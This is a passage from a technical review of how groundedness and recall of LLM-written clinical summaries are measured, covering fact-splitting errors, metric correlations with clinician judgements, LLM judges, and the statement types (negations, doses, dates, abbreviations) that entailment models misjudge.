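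Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 both to split their rephrased notes into facts and to judge them. For recall, they counted facts from the original note instead of its sentences, because they found this easier to interpret. When Llama 3.1 rephrased notes of more than 2,000 words in one go, its versions contained 101 facts on average and had a recall of 0.31. Rephrasing in chunks of about 150 words produced 297 facts and raised recall to 0.79, while precision fell from 0.90 to 0.87.

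That 0.31 is not comparable with the 79% that GPT-4o scored on discharge summaries in FACTEHR, because it measures how many facts survive rephrasing, while the 79% measures how many sentences a list of facts covers.

In both studies, the premise for recall is a list of facts. If Gemini skips a fact when it splits the rephrased note, the matching fact in the original counts as missing, even though the rephrased note contains it. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from the splitting. Using the rephrased note itself as the premise would avoid this.

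### How splitting can change the meaning

An LLM can also distort a sentence as it splits it, so that the judge checks a claim that isn't in the original text. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from answers to patients' medical questions. One answer said that if the tests were rare or uncommon, "they" might recommend seeing a specialist. GPT-4o-mini split this into three claims: "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The first two state the condition as fact, and the third omits it. Similarly, "Return if chest pain develops" in a discharge summary could become "Chest pain develops".

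Splitting can also drop a negation. Suppose a summary correctly states "No fever, cough or chest pain", and the LLM splits this into "No fever", "Cough" and "Chest pain". The source contradicts the last two, so a correct sentence adds two errors to the groundedness score. In a real example from Huang and colleagues, an answer mentioned laxatives for quick weight loss but advised against them. Two prompts each produced a claim that the answer mentions laxatives as an option or method, and both claims left out the advice against them.

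A claim with a pronoun or another vague reference can fail because the judge can't resolve the reference, but it can also pass too easily. When Huang and colleagues checked claims against medical literature, overly general ones seemed relevant to many documents, and the judge accepted them. Similarly, if the original sentence was about an effusion, "It is left sided" could pass because the record mentions a left-sided fracture elsewhere.

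The judge needs dates to check a trend such as the rise in creatinine, but they are easy to lose because they often appear only once, at the top of a note. The prompt in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* adds a date to every claim. The rule-based checker from Zeba and colleagues stores each statement as an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. But a dated fact is harder to entail. A summary that gives the right creatinine value without its date would not entail it, so recall could fall.

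### Adapting the method to medical answers

The prompt that turned "if the tests are rare" into a fact comes from FActScore, a method its developers tested on biographies. Most sentences in a biography state something about one person, while medical answers contain many conditions, instructions and reassurances. Huang and colleagues developed MedScore for medical answers. Its prompt describes the common failures and includes eight worked examples and the text surrounding each sentence. The LLM has to keep conditions and turn instructions such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" into statements.

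One test compared MedScore with FActScore and with VeriScore, which extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable. It used 300 replies by doctors on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, which an LLM had expanded with explanations and expressions of empathy. The last two columns show the share of claims judged true, first with the doctor's original reply as the source and then with only GPT-4o's own knowledge.

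| Method | Claims per answer | Valid claims in three answers | True according to the doctor's reply | True according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 | 80.9% | 32.0% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 | 93.4% | 70.5% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 | 94.4% | 81.9% |

Without a source text, scores vary by 50 percentage points depending on the method. With the doctor's reply as the source, which is closer to a groundedness check, they vary by 13 points. One reason for the difference is that GPT-4o tended to reject claims that can't be checked against medical knowledge, such as "I spoke to your doctor", while the judge that had the doctor's reply accepted many of them.

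VeriScore's scores are high partly because it leaves out some content. It found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, and Huang and colleagues excluded those answers from its average. On a second set of shorter, more informal answers from Yahoo, it found no claims in 54%, compared with 10% for MedScore. In the manual check, which covered only three answers, MedScore found three times as many valid claims as VeriScore.

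Filtering the claims afterwards didn't help much. A program called Core, which uses entailment to remove duplicate and unfaithful claims, cut MedScore's output from 13.6 to 8.2 claims per answer. In the three answers, the share of valid claims rose only from 72% to 73%, so Core removed valid and invalid claims at about the same rate.

MedScore would need changes before a hospital could use it on discharge summaries. It treats statements such as "you are experiencing pain" as unverifiable because no textbook can confirm them. But the patient's symptoms are among the main things to check in a discharge summary, and the patient's record can confirm them. Huang and colleagues recommend adapting the method to each type of text.

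### Comparing two systems fairly

To compare two systems that write summaries, a hospital should change only the summaries and keep these parts of the evaluation the same:

- The source notes and the method of selecting passages from them.
- The LLM that splits the text, its version and its prompt, with the same rules for headings, plans and duplicates.
- The unit that recall counts (sentences or facts), any weights, and whether the premise is the text or a list of facts.
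- The judge, its prompt and any threshold.
- The method of averaging, and the treatment of texts with no claims.

Passage selection can make a large difference. Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on one set of claims from LLM-written accounts of hospital stays. Its agreement with clinicians ranged from about 61% to 88%, depending on how it retrieved and presented the evidence.

The averaging method can change the overall score when texts differ in length. Suppose the source supports 5 of the 10 claims in one summary and all 90 claims in another. The mean of the two summaries' scores is 0.75, but the share of all claims that the source supports is 0.95.

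To measure recall, the hospital can fix the list of facts in advance. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a method in which clinicians define a small set of key facts, and the evaluation checks whether the summary includes each one. Every system is then tested against the same hypotheses, so errors in splitting the source into facts no longer affect the comparison. The quality of the list still depends on the clinicians' choices.

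Fact precision doesn't allow this, because each system writes its own text. Using the same LLM to split both texts helps, but it may split one more finely than the other. GPT-4o produced 2.37 facts per sentence from nursing notes and 1.28 from progress notes, so two systems with different writing styles could also get fact lists of very different lengths. Reporting the number of facts next to each score would show this difference. The hospital can also repeat the comparison using a second LLM to split the texts. If the ranking then reverses, the difference between the two systems' scores is too small to rely on.

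## How well do the scores agree with clinicians?

Researchers test a groundedness or relevance score by asking clinicians to mark errors in generated texts, scoring the same texts automatically, and measuring how closely the results match. Small entailment models have matched clinicians' marks moderately at best, and in some tests hardly at all, while LLM judges have usually done better. On narrow yes/no questions, a group of LLM judges has agreed with a panel of physicians at least as well as a single physician did.

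### Measuring agreement

The right statistic depends on the form of the judgements. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies of LLM judges, lists Cohen's kappa for categories and ratings, correlation for continuous scores, and measures such as F1 for right-or-wrong labels. An entailment model produces a continuous score, so tests of these models mostly report a correlation.

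The usual choice is the Pearson correlation, r. If x is a sentence's score and y is the share of the sentence that clinicians marked as wrong, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the sentences. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. A good groundedness score falls as errors increase, which makes r negative, so researchers usually reverse or drop the sign.

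Suppose clinicians mark G3, the false statement about chest pain, as the only error in the worked example. The table shows the entailment probabilities from three imaginary checkers and each checker's correlation with the clinicians' marks, with the sign reversed.

| Sentence | Share marked wrong | Checker A | Checker B | Checker C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (pneumonia) | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
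| G2 (doxycycline) | 0 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| G3 (chest pain) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| G4 (repeat X-ray) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Checker B's one mistake, a low score for the correct doxycycline sentence, lowers its correlation to 0.62. Checker C gives every sentence at least 0.90, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would accept the false statement about chest pain. Its correlation is still higher than B's because it gives G3 the lowest of its four scores. A correlation measures whether scores rise and fall with the clinicians' marks, so a hospital that wants to use a threshold has to test it separately.

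### What a correlation of 0.45 allows

The correlation between the score and the clinicians' error rates is r = 0.45. Squaring this gives about 0.20, so a straight-line prediction from the score accounts for about 20% of the variation in the error rates.

The correlation can also be expressed as how often using the score would correctly pick which of two random sentences has more errors. If scores and error rates both followed bell curves, this probability would be ½ + arcsin(r)/π, or about 65% for r = 0.45, compared with 50% for guessing.

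This agreement is too weak to support decisions about single sentences, such as deleting one or filing it without reading it. The scores can help a reviewer decide which sentences to check first, since errors should be somewhat more common among the low-scoring ones.

A weak score can also be good enough to compare two systems. Over hundreds of sentences, the score's random mistakes tend to cancel out, so a real difference between the systems' error rates can show up in their average scores. But mistakes that depend on the style of the text don't cancel out. If a score is biased towards copied wording, for example, it will be biased towards the system that copies more, however many sentences are averaged.

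### A baseline from 2023

In 2023, Adams and colleagues tested a range of metrics on 29 summaries of real hospital stays at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York. They chose patients with HIV because these patients often have several other conditions and complicated stays. A Longformer model, much weaker than current LLMs, wrote the summaries.

The researchers first highlighted the "summary elements" in each text. These were conditions, medicines, procedures and actions such as "discharged to home". Whole sentences often contained too much for one label. Six clinicians then checked the elements against the patients' notes, 703 notes in all, and gave each element one of four labels:

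- No visible mistakes.
- Not in Notes: the notes don't mention the element.
- Incorrect details: the notes mention it, but the summary gets something about it wrong.
- Missing details: the summary leaves out something important about it, which could mislead the reader.

The clinicians found a mistake in 18% of the elements: incorrect details in 11%, Not in Notes in 4% and missing details in 3%. They rated 57% of the incorrect details as critical, meaning the mistake could harm the patient's present or future treatment.

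Adams and colleagues defined a sentence's error rate as the share of its elements with any mistake, so a sentence with one wrong element out of four has a rate of 0.25. They then correlated each metric with this rate over all 245 sentences:

| Method | Correlation with clinicians |
|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.539 |
| CTC | 0.507 |
| Share of words copied from the source | 0.457 |
| SummaC (general entailment model) | 0.453 |
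| Entailment model trained on MedNLI | 0.450 |

BARTScore measures how probable the summary sentence is under a language model, given the source. CTC estimates how many of the sentence's words are "fake", using a model trained to detect words that another program had filled in. Neither version in the table was trained on clinical text.

With 245 sentences, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.54. The interval should probably be wider, because sentences from the same summary tend to resemble each other. The ranking of the metrics is therefore uncertain, and the two entailment models are effectively tied.

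The tie doesn't show whether clinical training helps, because the two models also differed in other ways. SummaC scores each source sentence separately and gives a continuous result. The MedNLI model read the selected sentences together, and the researchers converted its label to −1, 0 or 1. A score with only three values can't separate a slightly doubtful sentence from a very doubtful one, which may have offset any benefit from the clinical training.

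### Short passages and missing details

The choice of source sentences also affected the results. Adams and colleagues ran 42 versions of the metrics with seven ways of selecting passages. The method that picked the fewest sentences, 1.1 on average, gave the highest average correlation, 0.46. Results varied most when the metrics received as much of the source as they could process, and the worst version had a correlation of −0.17, meaning its scores were slightly higher for sentences with more errors.

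Shortening the other side of the comparison helped too. BARTScore's correlation was 0.516 when it scored one summary sentence at a time, but 0.438 when it processed the whole summary at once. (These figures are for versions trained on clinical text.)

Using one sentence as the premise works best on average, but it works poorly for claims about trends, such as "Creatinine rose", which one sentence can't confirm. The average barely reflects this if the test set contains few such claims. A hospital whose summaries describe many trends might get a different result.

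All the metrics did poorly at detecting missing details. One summary described a patient as walking independently without mentioning that he needed a walker. Another gave the date a patient was admitted to the infectious disease service but left out the reason, which was spitting up blood. The notes entail the statement about the date, so it should be scored as grounded. Fact recall could detect the omission, but only if the reason is on the list of facts to look for.

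The best metric also depended on the type of error. The entailment models did best on incorrect details, which resemble the contradictions in their training data, while CTC did best on content that was not in the notes. Because missing details made up only 3% of elements, a metric could detect none of them and still have a fairly high overall correlation.

### Copied text

The simplest method in the table counts how many of a sentence's words also appear in the source. Although it ignores what the words mean, its agreement with the clinicians (0.457) was about as high as either entailment model's.

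Copying worked as a signal because the Longformer model copied so much. On average, 95% of the words in its summaries came from the source, compared with 88% in clinicians' summaries, and its copied stretches were much longer. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the figures are clear. When nearly everything is copied, the few words that don't appear in the notes are often invented.

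Copying is an unreliable guide to accuracy, though. For example, the outdated recommendation "Rest" was a word-for-word copy. The share of copied words correlated at 0.39 with content not in the notes, 0.25 with incorrect details and only 0.02 with missing details.

The entailment models measured more than copying. When the researchers combined each entailment score with the share of copied words, the correlation rose to 0.524 for SummaC and 0.535 for the MedNLI model. Combining two measures of the same thing would have raised it very little.

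Adams and colleagues also looked at the quarter of sentences with the least copying, about 61 sentences. On these, the correlation for the general version of BARTScore fell to 0.30, while the two versions trained on clinical text reached 0.42 and 0.43. Clinical training may therefore matter more for LLMs that paraphrase, as current ones tend to. The researchers recommend that anyone who tests a metric also report its correlation with copying.

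### Deleted facts and natural errors

Unsupported statements are rare in good summaries, which makes testing slow. Asgari and colleagues found them in 1.47% of sentences. At that rate, clinicians would have to read 500 sentences to find about seven errors. If a checker caught five of the seven, its true detection rate could be from about 29% to 96%. Researchers therefore often create errors on purpose.

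A team at Amazon tested whether results on such errors carry over to natural ones. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, started with conversations between doctors and patients and the clinical notes that go with them. They made the first set of errors by changing the conversation instead of the note:

1. An LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, listed the facts in a note and selected some number of them, N.
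2. An LLM rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of those facts while keeping the conversation natural. If the fact was knee pain, for instance, the patient no longer mentioned the knee.
3. Medical scribes checked the new transcript and corrected any leftover mentions. They had to correct 428 lines in 570 transcripts.
4. The note stayed the same, so it now contained N facts without support.

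For the second set, four LLMs wrote notes from the conversations, using prompts of varying complexity. Clinical scribes labelled each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or free of factual error. The researchers counted every statement with one of the first three labels as an error.

They then correlated each metric with the number of errors in each set:

| Method | Deleted facts | Natural errors |
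|---|---|---|
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| SummaC, trained | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One LLM prompt that counts unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by MiniLM embeddings | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by BioBERT embeddings | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Facts from both texts, matched by an LLM | 0.43 | 0.36 |
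| Facts from the note, checked by an LLM against the whole transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |

FENICE splits a summary into claims and scores them with an entailment model. It was the best method on deleted facts but close to useless on natural errors. SummaC and AlignScore had correlations near zero on natural errors. The table gives absolute values, so a small positive number could be a weak negative correlation.

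The methods that extracted facts from both the transcript and the note kept most of their accuracy. Their results on natural errors have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the differences between 0.32, 0.36 and 0.37 don't mean much. Two of these methods accept a fact from the note if its embedding is similar enough to that of some fact from the transcript, without judging entailment. This could fail badly on negation, since "chest pain" and "no chest pain" probably have similar embeddings.

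Checking facts against a list of extracted facts worked better than checking them against the whole transcript, which surprised the researchers. They suggest this is because the list gives the LLM less text to search. Adams and colleagues' result for short passages is consistent with this explanation.

BN and colleagues attribute FENICE's drop to the subtlety of natural errors. When a fact has been deleted from the transcript, the note's claim about it is clearly neutral. A misunderstanding is subtler because the transcript discusses the same subject and the note is only slightly wrong about it.

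Two features of the test may also have contributed. The researchers chose how many facts to delete, and a wide spread in the number of errors makes a high correlation easier to reach. They also correlated every metric with a count of errors, while SummaC and AlignScore average over sentences. One error lowers the average less in a long note than in a short one, though both add one to the count. This puts averaging metrics at some disadvantage, but it applies to both sets, so it doesn't explain FENICE's drop.

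A good result on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work on a hospital's own summaries. A bad result may be more informative, because a checker that can't detect a fact with no support anywhere is unlikely to detect a subtle distortion. It isn't conclusive, though, since one prompt in the study, which asked the LLM to list unsupported facts, scored only 0.13 on deleted facts but 0.23 on natural errors.

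### Entailment models and LLM judges on the same notes

When testing DOCLENS, Xie and colleagues compared three models as judges of claim recall, the share of claims in a clinician's note that the generated note entails. The models were the entailment model TRUE, the small open LLM Mistral, and GPT-4. Five medical experts also estimated claim recall by reading the notes, with three experts assigned to each pair.

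The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of the scores themselves. Each row is one section of the clinical note.

| Section | TRUE | GPT-4, same pairs | Mistral | GPT-4, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 0.710 | 0.953 | 0.627 | 0.682 |
| Assessment and plan | 0.251 | 0.522 | 0.342 | 0.702 |

GPT-4 has a different result in each comparison because the experts rated only the pairs of notes where the two judges disagreed about which note was more complete. This saved the experts' time, but TRUE's 0.710 and Mistral's 0.627 come from different notes, so they aren't comparable. The test also exaggerates the gap between judges because it leaves out the pairs they agreed on, which were the majority.

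TRUE did much worse on the assessment and plan than on the physical examination. This may be because examination findings are mostly short statements such as "lungs clear", while the plan contains reasoning and instructions. But GPT-4 also did worse on the same plans, so those pairs may simply have been harder.

Mistral often marked claims as fully supported when they were only partly supported. In one case, the clinician's note reported no abdominal masses or tenderness, but the generated note mentioned only the lack of tenderness. Mistral marked the claim as supported, with the explanation that no tenderness could mean no masses. Such mistakes raise recall, which makes an incomplete note look complete.

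### Finding the exact words that are wrong

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the harder task of marking the unsupported words in summaries written for patients. To check the summaries against, GPT-4 was given only the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. Two medical students in their final years of training had marked the same 200 summaries, half of them written by doctors and half by LLMs.

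On the LLM-written summaries, GPT-4's best F1 was 0.16. It found 21.5% of the errors, and only 13% of the passages it marked were errors. On the doctors' summaries, its best F1 was 0.20. A program that flagged any medical term in the summary that didn't appear in the source had an F1 between 0.06 and 0.11. The study didn't test an entailment model.

These figures look poor next to the others partly because the task was demanding. The students both found only 59% of the errors in the LLM-written summaries before they discussed their answers. Each student took about 18 minutes to mark a doctor's summary and 12 minutes to mark an LLM's, plus time to settle disagreements. The most common errors were unsupported words such as "mild", which are easy to overlook and don't always matter. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the study is better evidence of how hard the task is than of what LLMs can now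 do.

### A jury of ten models

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a much narrower task, in which LLMs came close to matching physicians. For each of 30 hospital patients, physicians chose three key facts that a discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Ten LLMs and seven physicians then voted on whether a generated summary included each fact. The physicians' majority vote was the reference for the LLMs' majority vote.

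On summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81. The seven physicians had an average kappa of 0.67 when each was compared with the majority of the other six. On summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 0.75. The jury also did much better than any of its ten members alone.

The results come from 90 votes per system, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval is 0.66 to 0.92 for the jury's 0.81 and 0.49 to 0.83 for a single physician. The researchers decided in advance to count the jury as no worse than a physician if it was at most 0.10 worse. The paper reports that the jury passed on the DeepSeek summaries, but the interval for the difference extends to 0.11 worse, slightly past that limit.

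The comparison also pits ten LLM voters against one physician. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, for physicians as well as LLMs, so three physicians voting together would probably have scored above 0.67. The result does support using an LLM jury in place of one reviewer, which is the choice most hospitals would face.

The kappa measures agreement only on whether a key fact was present, which is a question of relevance. The jury also looked for statements that contradicted the key facts, but the physicians didn't vote on those. The jury checks only three facts per patient, so an invented diagnosis elsewhere in the summary wouldn't affect the result.

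### Grading the risk of a whole text

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing groundedness. Twelve physicians checked 840 generated texts for errors against the input and graded the texts on a four-level scale from no risk to high risk. The texts included visit notes, radiology summaries, answers about medicines and Spanish translations of hospital summaries.

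LLM judges then graded the same texts. GPT-4o flagged 83.5% of the texts that physicians considered unsafe (the two higher levels) and accepted 86.1% of the safe ones. It did worse at assigning the exact level, with an average F1 of 0.545.

The researchers also developed a training method called MedVAL. An LLM writes good and deliberately flawed texts, grades them, and keeps only those where its grade matches the intended flaw. After training on these examples, Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, caught 83.9% of the unsafe texts and accepted 75.2% of the safe ones.

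Most of the test texts also had errors added on purpose. The researchers prompted an LLM to include errors of a randomly chosen severity, but it didn't always comply and sometimes made unprompted errors too. Given the Amazon team's results, accuracy could be lower on texts with only unprompted errors.

Unsafe texts were also far more common in the study than they should be in a hospital. The published figures imply that physicians considered about 56% of the texts unsafe. At that rate, about 88% of GPT-4o's alarms would be correct. If only 5% of a hospital's summaries were unsafe and GPT-4o's error rates stayed the same, only about 24% of its alarms would be correct, so reviewers would spend most of their time on safe summaries.

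### Results from 2026

Small entailment models still seem to agree only weakly with human readers when current LLMs write the text. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used a small DeBERTa entailment model to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores had a correlation of 0.304 with one annotator's marks on 51 outputs, but with so few outputs, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.53. Their correlation with the marks for unsupported claims, the category closest to groundedness, was close to zero.

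In the same study, giving the LLMs related research abstracts raised the average entailment probability by 0.0125. The increase was statistically significant across 1,800 pairs of summaries (p < 0.0001), so the score almost certainly rose. But the score was so weakly related to the annotator's marks that its rise can't show that the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims.

Dua and colleagues found that SummaC scores were only weakly related to how much LLM-written discharge summaries overlapped with physicians' summaries on facts that the notes supported. This result is less damaging because SummaC doesn't measure overlap with a physician's text.

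Newer LLM judges don't always agree with clinicians either. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label source sentences on their three-level scale. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two labels are one level apart. GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.454 with one clinician and 0.414 with another, while the two clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.647. These figures don't show that GPT-5-mini is a worse judge than the older models in the jury, because the task was harder than finding a key fact and a single clinician's labels contain more random mistakes than a majority vote.

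Agreement can also vary between tasks for the same judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested LLMs that graded answers to diagnostic and management cases, a different skill from checking groundedness. On emergency cases, Claude agreed with physicians 91% of the time, compared with 88% between physicians. On another set of diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28–30% of the time, while Gemini reached 68%. No single model matched the agreement between physicians on all five sets of cases.

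Voting doesn't always help as much as it did with key facts. *AI Consilium* (2026) compares five LLM judges with clinicians. The best judge matched the human ratings on only some of the eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. The paper recommends testing a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

Voting can fail if the LLMs share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and four LLM judges decided whether 50 answers handled uncertainty appropriately. The stricter clinician approved 52% of the answers and the other approved 70%. All four LLMs were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. A majority vote would not correct this shared leniency, however well the judges agreed with each other. GPT-4o's tendency to accept unsupported claims in FACTEHR would also be a problem for a jury if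 the other members shared it.

The gap between the two clinicians also shows how much a judge's apparent accuracy can depend on who sets the standard. The judge's instructions matter too. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a judge told to treat every statement without direct support as a hallucination will flag legitimate medical inferences. The Amazon team counted inferences as errors, so a checker that accepted them would have scored worse in that study than in one where clinicians allowed them. Before its reviewers start marking, a hospital testing a judge needs to decide whether reasonable inferences count as errors.

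## Which clinical statements do entailment models misjudge?

Entailment models tend to misjudge statements whose truth depends on a small word, a number, a date or medical knowledge missing from the notes. Few studies have measured these error types separately. The evidence is better for negation and numbers than for family history, and much of it comes from older models.

The table gives an example of each type. Examples marked "MedNLI" are real pairs that most of the models in Romanov and Shivade's 2018 study got wrong. The others are constructed, so the wrong labels shown for them are ones a model would likely give.

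| Error type | Premise | Hypothesis | Right label | Wrong label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Head CT was negative for bleed. | The patient has intracranial hemorrhage. | Contradiction | Neutral | MedNLI |
| "Ruled out" | Pulmonary embolism ruled out. | The patient had a pulmonary embolism. | Contradiction | Entailment | Constructed |
| Dose | Given doxycycline 100 mg daily. | The patient took doxycycline 100 mg twice daily. | Contradiction | Entailment | Constructed |
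| Laboratory value | WBC 12, Hct 41. | WBC slightly elevated. | Entailment | Contradiction | MedNLI |
| Order of events | Cough since March. Started ramipril in May. | Ramipril caused the cough. | Contradiction | Entailment | Constructed |
| Abbreviation | History of MS. | The patient has multiple sclerosis. | Neutral | Entailment | Constructed |
| Suspected diagnosis | Treated for possible sepsis. | The patient had sepsis. | Neutral | Entailment | Constructed |
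| Family history | Mother had breast cancer. | The patient has had breast cancer. | Neutral | Entailment | Constructed |

### Negation and "ruled out"

A negation may be a single short word in a sentence that otherwise matches the claim. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, describe a discharge report in which staff monitored a patient "off antibiotics" for more than 24 hours. The LLM Falcon summarised this as the patient receiving antibiotics for 24 hours. A checker that relies on shared words would probably accept this summary, because only "off" separates it from the source.

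The neural models that Romanov and Shivade tested, which predate today's transformers, interpreted at most about 75% of negations correctly. In both of the negation errors they print, the predicted label was neutral instead of contradiction. This mistake doesn't change fact precision, but it would leave the claim off a list of contradictions for a reviewer to check first.

Clinicians also negate without using a negative word. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) gives the examples "NAD", for "no abnormality detected", and "normal chest x-ray". "Rule out" is harder still, because its meaning depends on the tense. "PE ruled out" means the patient doesn't have a pulmonary embolism, while "rule out PE" on a scan request means a doctor suspects one.

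Tools that match text by similarity can reverse a negation. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that maps a patient's symptoms to a standard list of terms. In 26 cases, the patient had denied a symptom but the system mapped it to a positive term, so "denied hemoptysis" became "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood). Groundedness checkers that match facts by their embeddings could fail in the same way, although this system doesn't judge entailment.

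### Doses, units and laboratory values

Recognizing that a white blood cell count of 12 is slightly raised requires knowing the normal range and comparing the count with it. Romanov and Shivade found that models rarely did this unless the same number appeared several times in their training data. Their models also labelled "He has poor O2 stats" neutral for a patient whose oxygen saturation had fallen to 81–82%.

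Later models also did worse on statements with numbers. *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,400 statements that experts wrote to be either entailed or contradicted by breast cancer trial reports. BioBERT, a transformer trained on biomedical text, had an F1 of 0.69 on ordinary statements and 0.59 on those with numbers or comparisons such as "fewer".

Units can lead an entailment model to reject a correct claim or accept a wrong one. It may reject "0.5 g" in a summary when the notes have "500 mg", because the texts look different, or accept "50 mg" in place of "50 mcg", a dose a thousand times smaller. Laboratories also use different units for the same test, so a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL in an American record is about 106 µmol/L in a British one. Ordinary software can convert units exactly, so a hospital could compare numbers with fixed rules and leave the rest of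 the claim to the entailment model. The rules would still have to match each number to the right drug or test.

### Dates and the order of events

Words such as "previous" and "current" change meaning as treatment goes on. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tested LLMs on scenarios like this one. A patient's dose rose from 15 mg to 20 mg six weeks ago, and an AI assistant now proposes 25 mg, with a return to the previous dose if there are side effects. That previous dose would be 20 mg, but the record lists "Previous Dose: 15mg". A grader then criticises the assistant's choice, sometimes wrongly, and the LLM under test must decide whether the grader is right.

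GPT-5.2 had a balanced accuracy of 0.156 without reasoning, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 0.94 at every setting. The test used only ten scenarios, all built on the same ambiguity, so the results are weak evidence about other time expressions. They suggest that working through the timeline helps, but a small entailment model produces its label in one pass and has no reasoning step to extend.

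Ekekezie also cites two errors from other studies. In one, 12 of 13 LLMs failed a case in which a patient's cough began before the patient took an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood pressure drug that often causes coughing. Most of them attributed the cough to the drug. In the other, an LLM checking a clinical document reported a conflict between a patient who "remained intubated" after a procedure and one who was "extubated the following day". Both statements can be true because they refer to different days.

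### Abbreviations

"MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. A full cardiology note would usually make the meaning clear. If the checker selects only the sentence "History of MS", the model can rely only on which meaning was most common in its training data.

The reverse problem occurs when one thing has several names. The NLI4CT paper mentions that the breast cancer drug trastuzumab has six brand names and the gene ERBB2 more than 20 aliases. If the notes use one name and the summary another, a model that doesn't recognize the names as synonyms will label a correct claim neutral, which makes groundedness look too low. Ambiguous abbreviations tend to have the opposite effect.

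Some misjudged pairs require a model to both expand an abbreviation and make a medical inference. In one MedNLI pair, the premise is "No CP or fevers" and the hypothesis is that the patient has no angina. The model has to expand "CP" to "chest pain" and recognize angina as a kind of chest pain. Most of Romanov and Shivade's models predicted neutral.

### Suspected and confirmed diagnoses

Radiologists often mention a disease only as a possibility. *NegBio* (2017) describes a tool that separates negative findings in radiology reports from uncertain ones, which are those in equivocal or hypothetical statements. NLI has no label for uncertainty. If the notes mention possible sepsis and the summary reports sepsis, the right label is neutral, the same as for a disease the notes never mention. A reviewer may want to separate these two errors, because an LLM that turns suspicions into diagnoses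 needs a different correction from one that invents diseases.

Entailment models usually miss the opposite error, where a summary understates how certain the notes are. Suppose the notes contain "CT confirms pneumonia" and the summary reads "The patient may have pneumonia". Most models would accept the claim, because anything certain is also possible. But a reader would wrongly conclude that the diagnosis is still open.

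A summary can misstate the status of a plan in the same way. In the discharge report that Das and colleagues studied, the hospital had already rescheduled a biopsy, but Falcon's summary presented it as a recommendation. A doctor who read only the summary might order a second biopsy.

### Family history

Notes often list relatives' illnesses under a heading, such as "Family history: diabetes, stroke". If software splits the note into sentences and drops the heading, "Diabetes, stroke" looks like a list of the patient's own illnesses. Keeping the heading with each sentence would prevent this error.

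MedNLI may also train models to attribute any disease mentioned to the patient, because all its premises come from the Past Medical History section, where that is usually correct. However, no study seems to have measured how often entailment models confuse patients with their relatives. The closest evidence comes from *NSIDDx*, whose system mapped "No remarkable family history" to hereditary fructose intolerance, a rare inherited disease.

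### Does "creatinine 400" entail "kidney impairment"?

A creatinine of 400 µmol/L is several times the normal level, and nearly any doctor would conclude that the patient's kidneys are impaired. Whether the notes entail this depends on the labelling rule. The label is neutral under a strict rule that counts only what someone wrote, but entailment under a permissive rule that also counts anything a clinician would confidently infer.

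The choice can change a score completely. Suppose the source notes read "Creatinine 400 µmol/L. Temperature 39.2°C. Given doxycycline", and a summary makes five claims (all constructed):

| Claim | Strict view | Permissive view |
|---|---|---|
| The creatinine was 400 µmol/L. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The patient had a fever. | Neutral | Entailment |
| The patient received an antibiotic. | Neutral | Entailment |
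| The patient has kidney impairment. | Neutral | Entailment |
| The patient has acute kidney injury. | Neutral | Neutral |

Fact precision is 0.2 on the strict view and 0.8 on the permissive one. The last claim fails on both because a single high result doesn't show whether the damage is new. A middle rule could allow definitions (doxycycline is an antibiotic, 39.2°C is a fever) but not new diagnoses, which would give a fact precision of 0.6.

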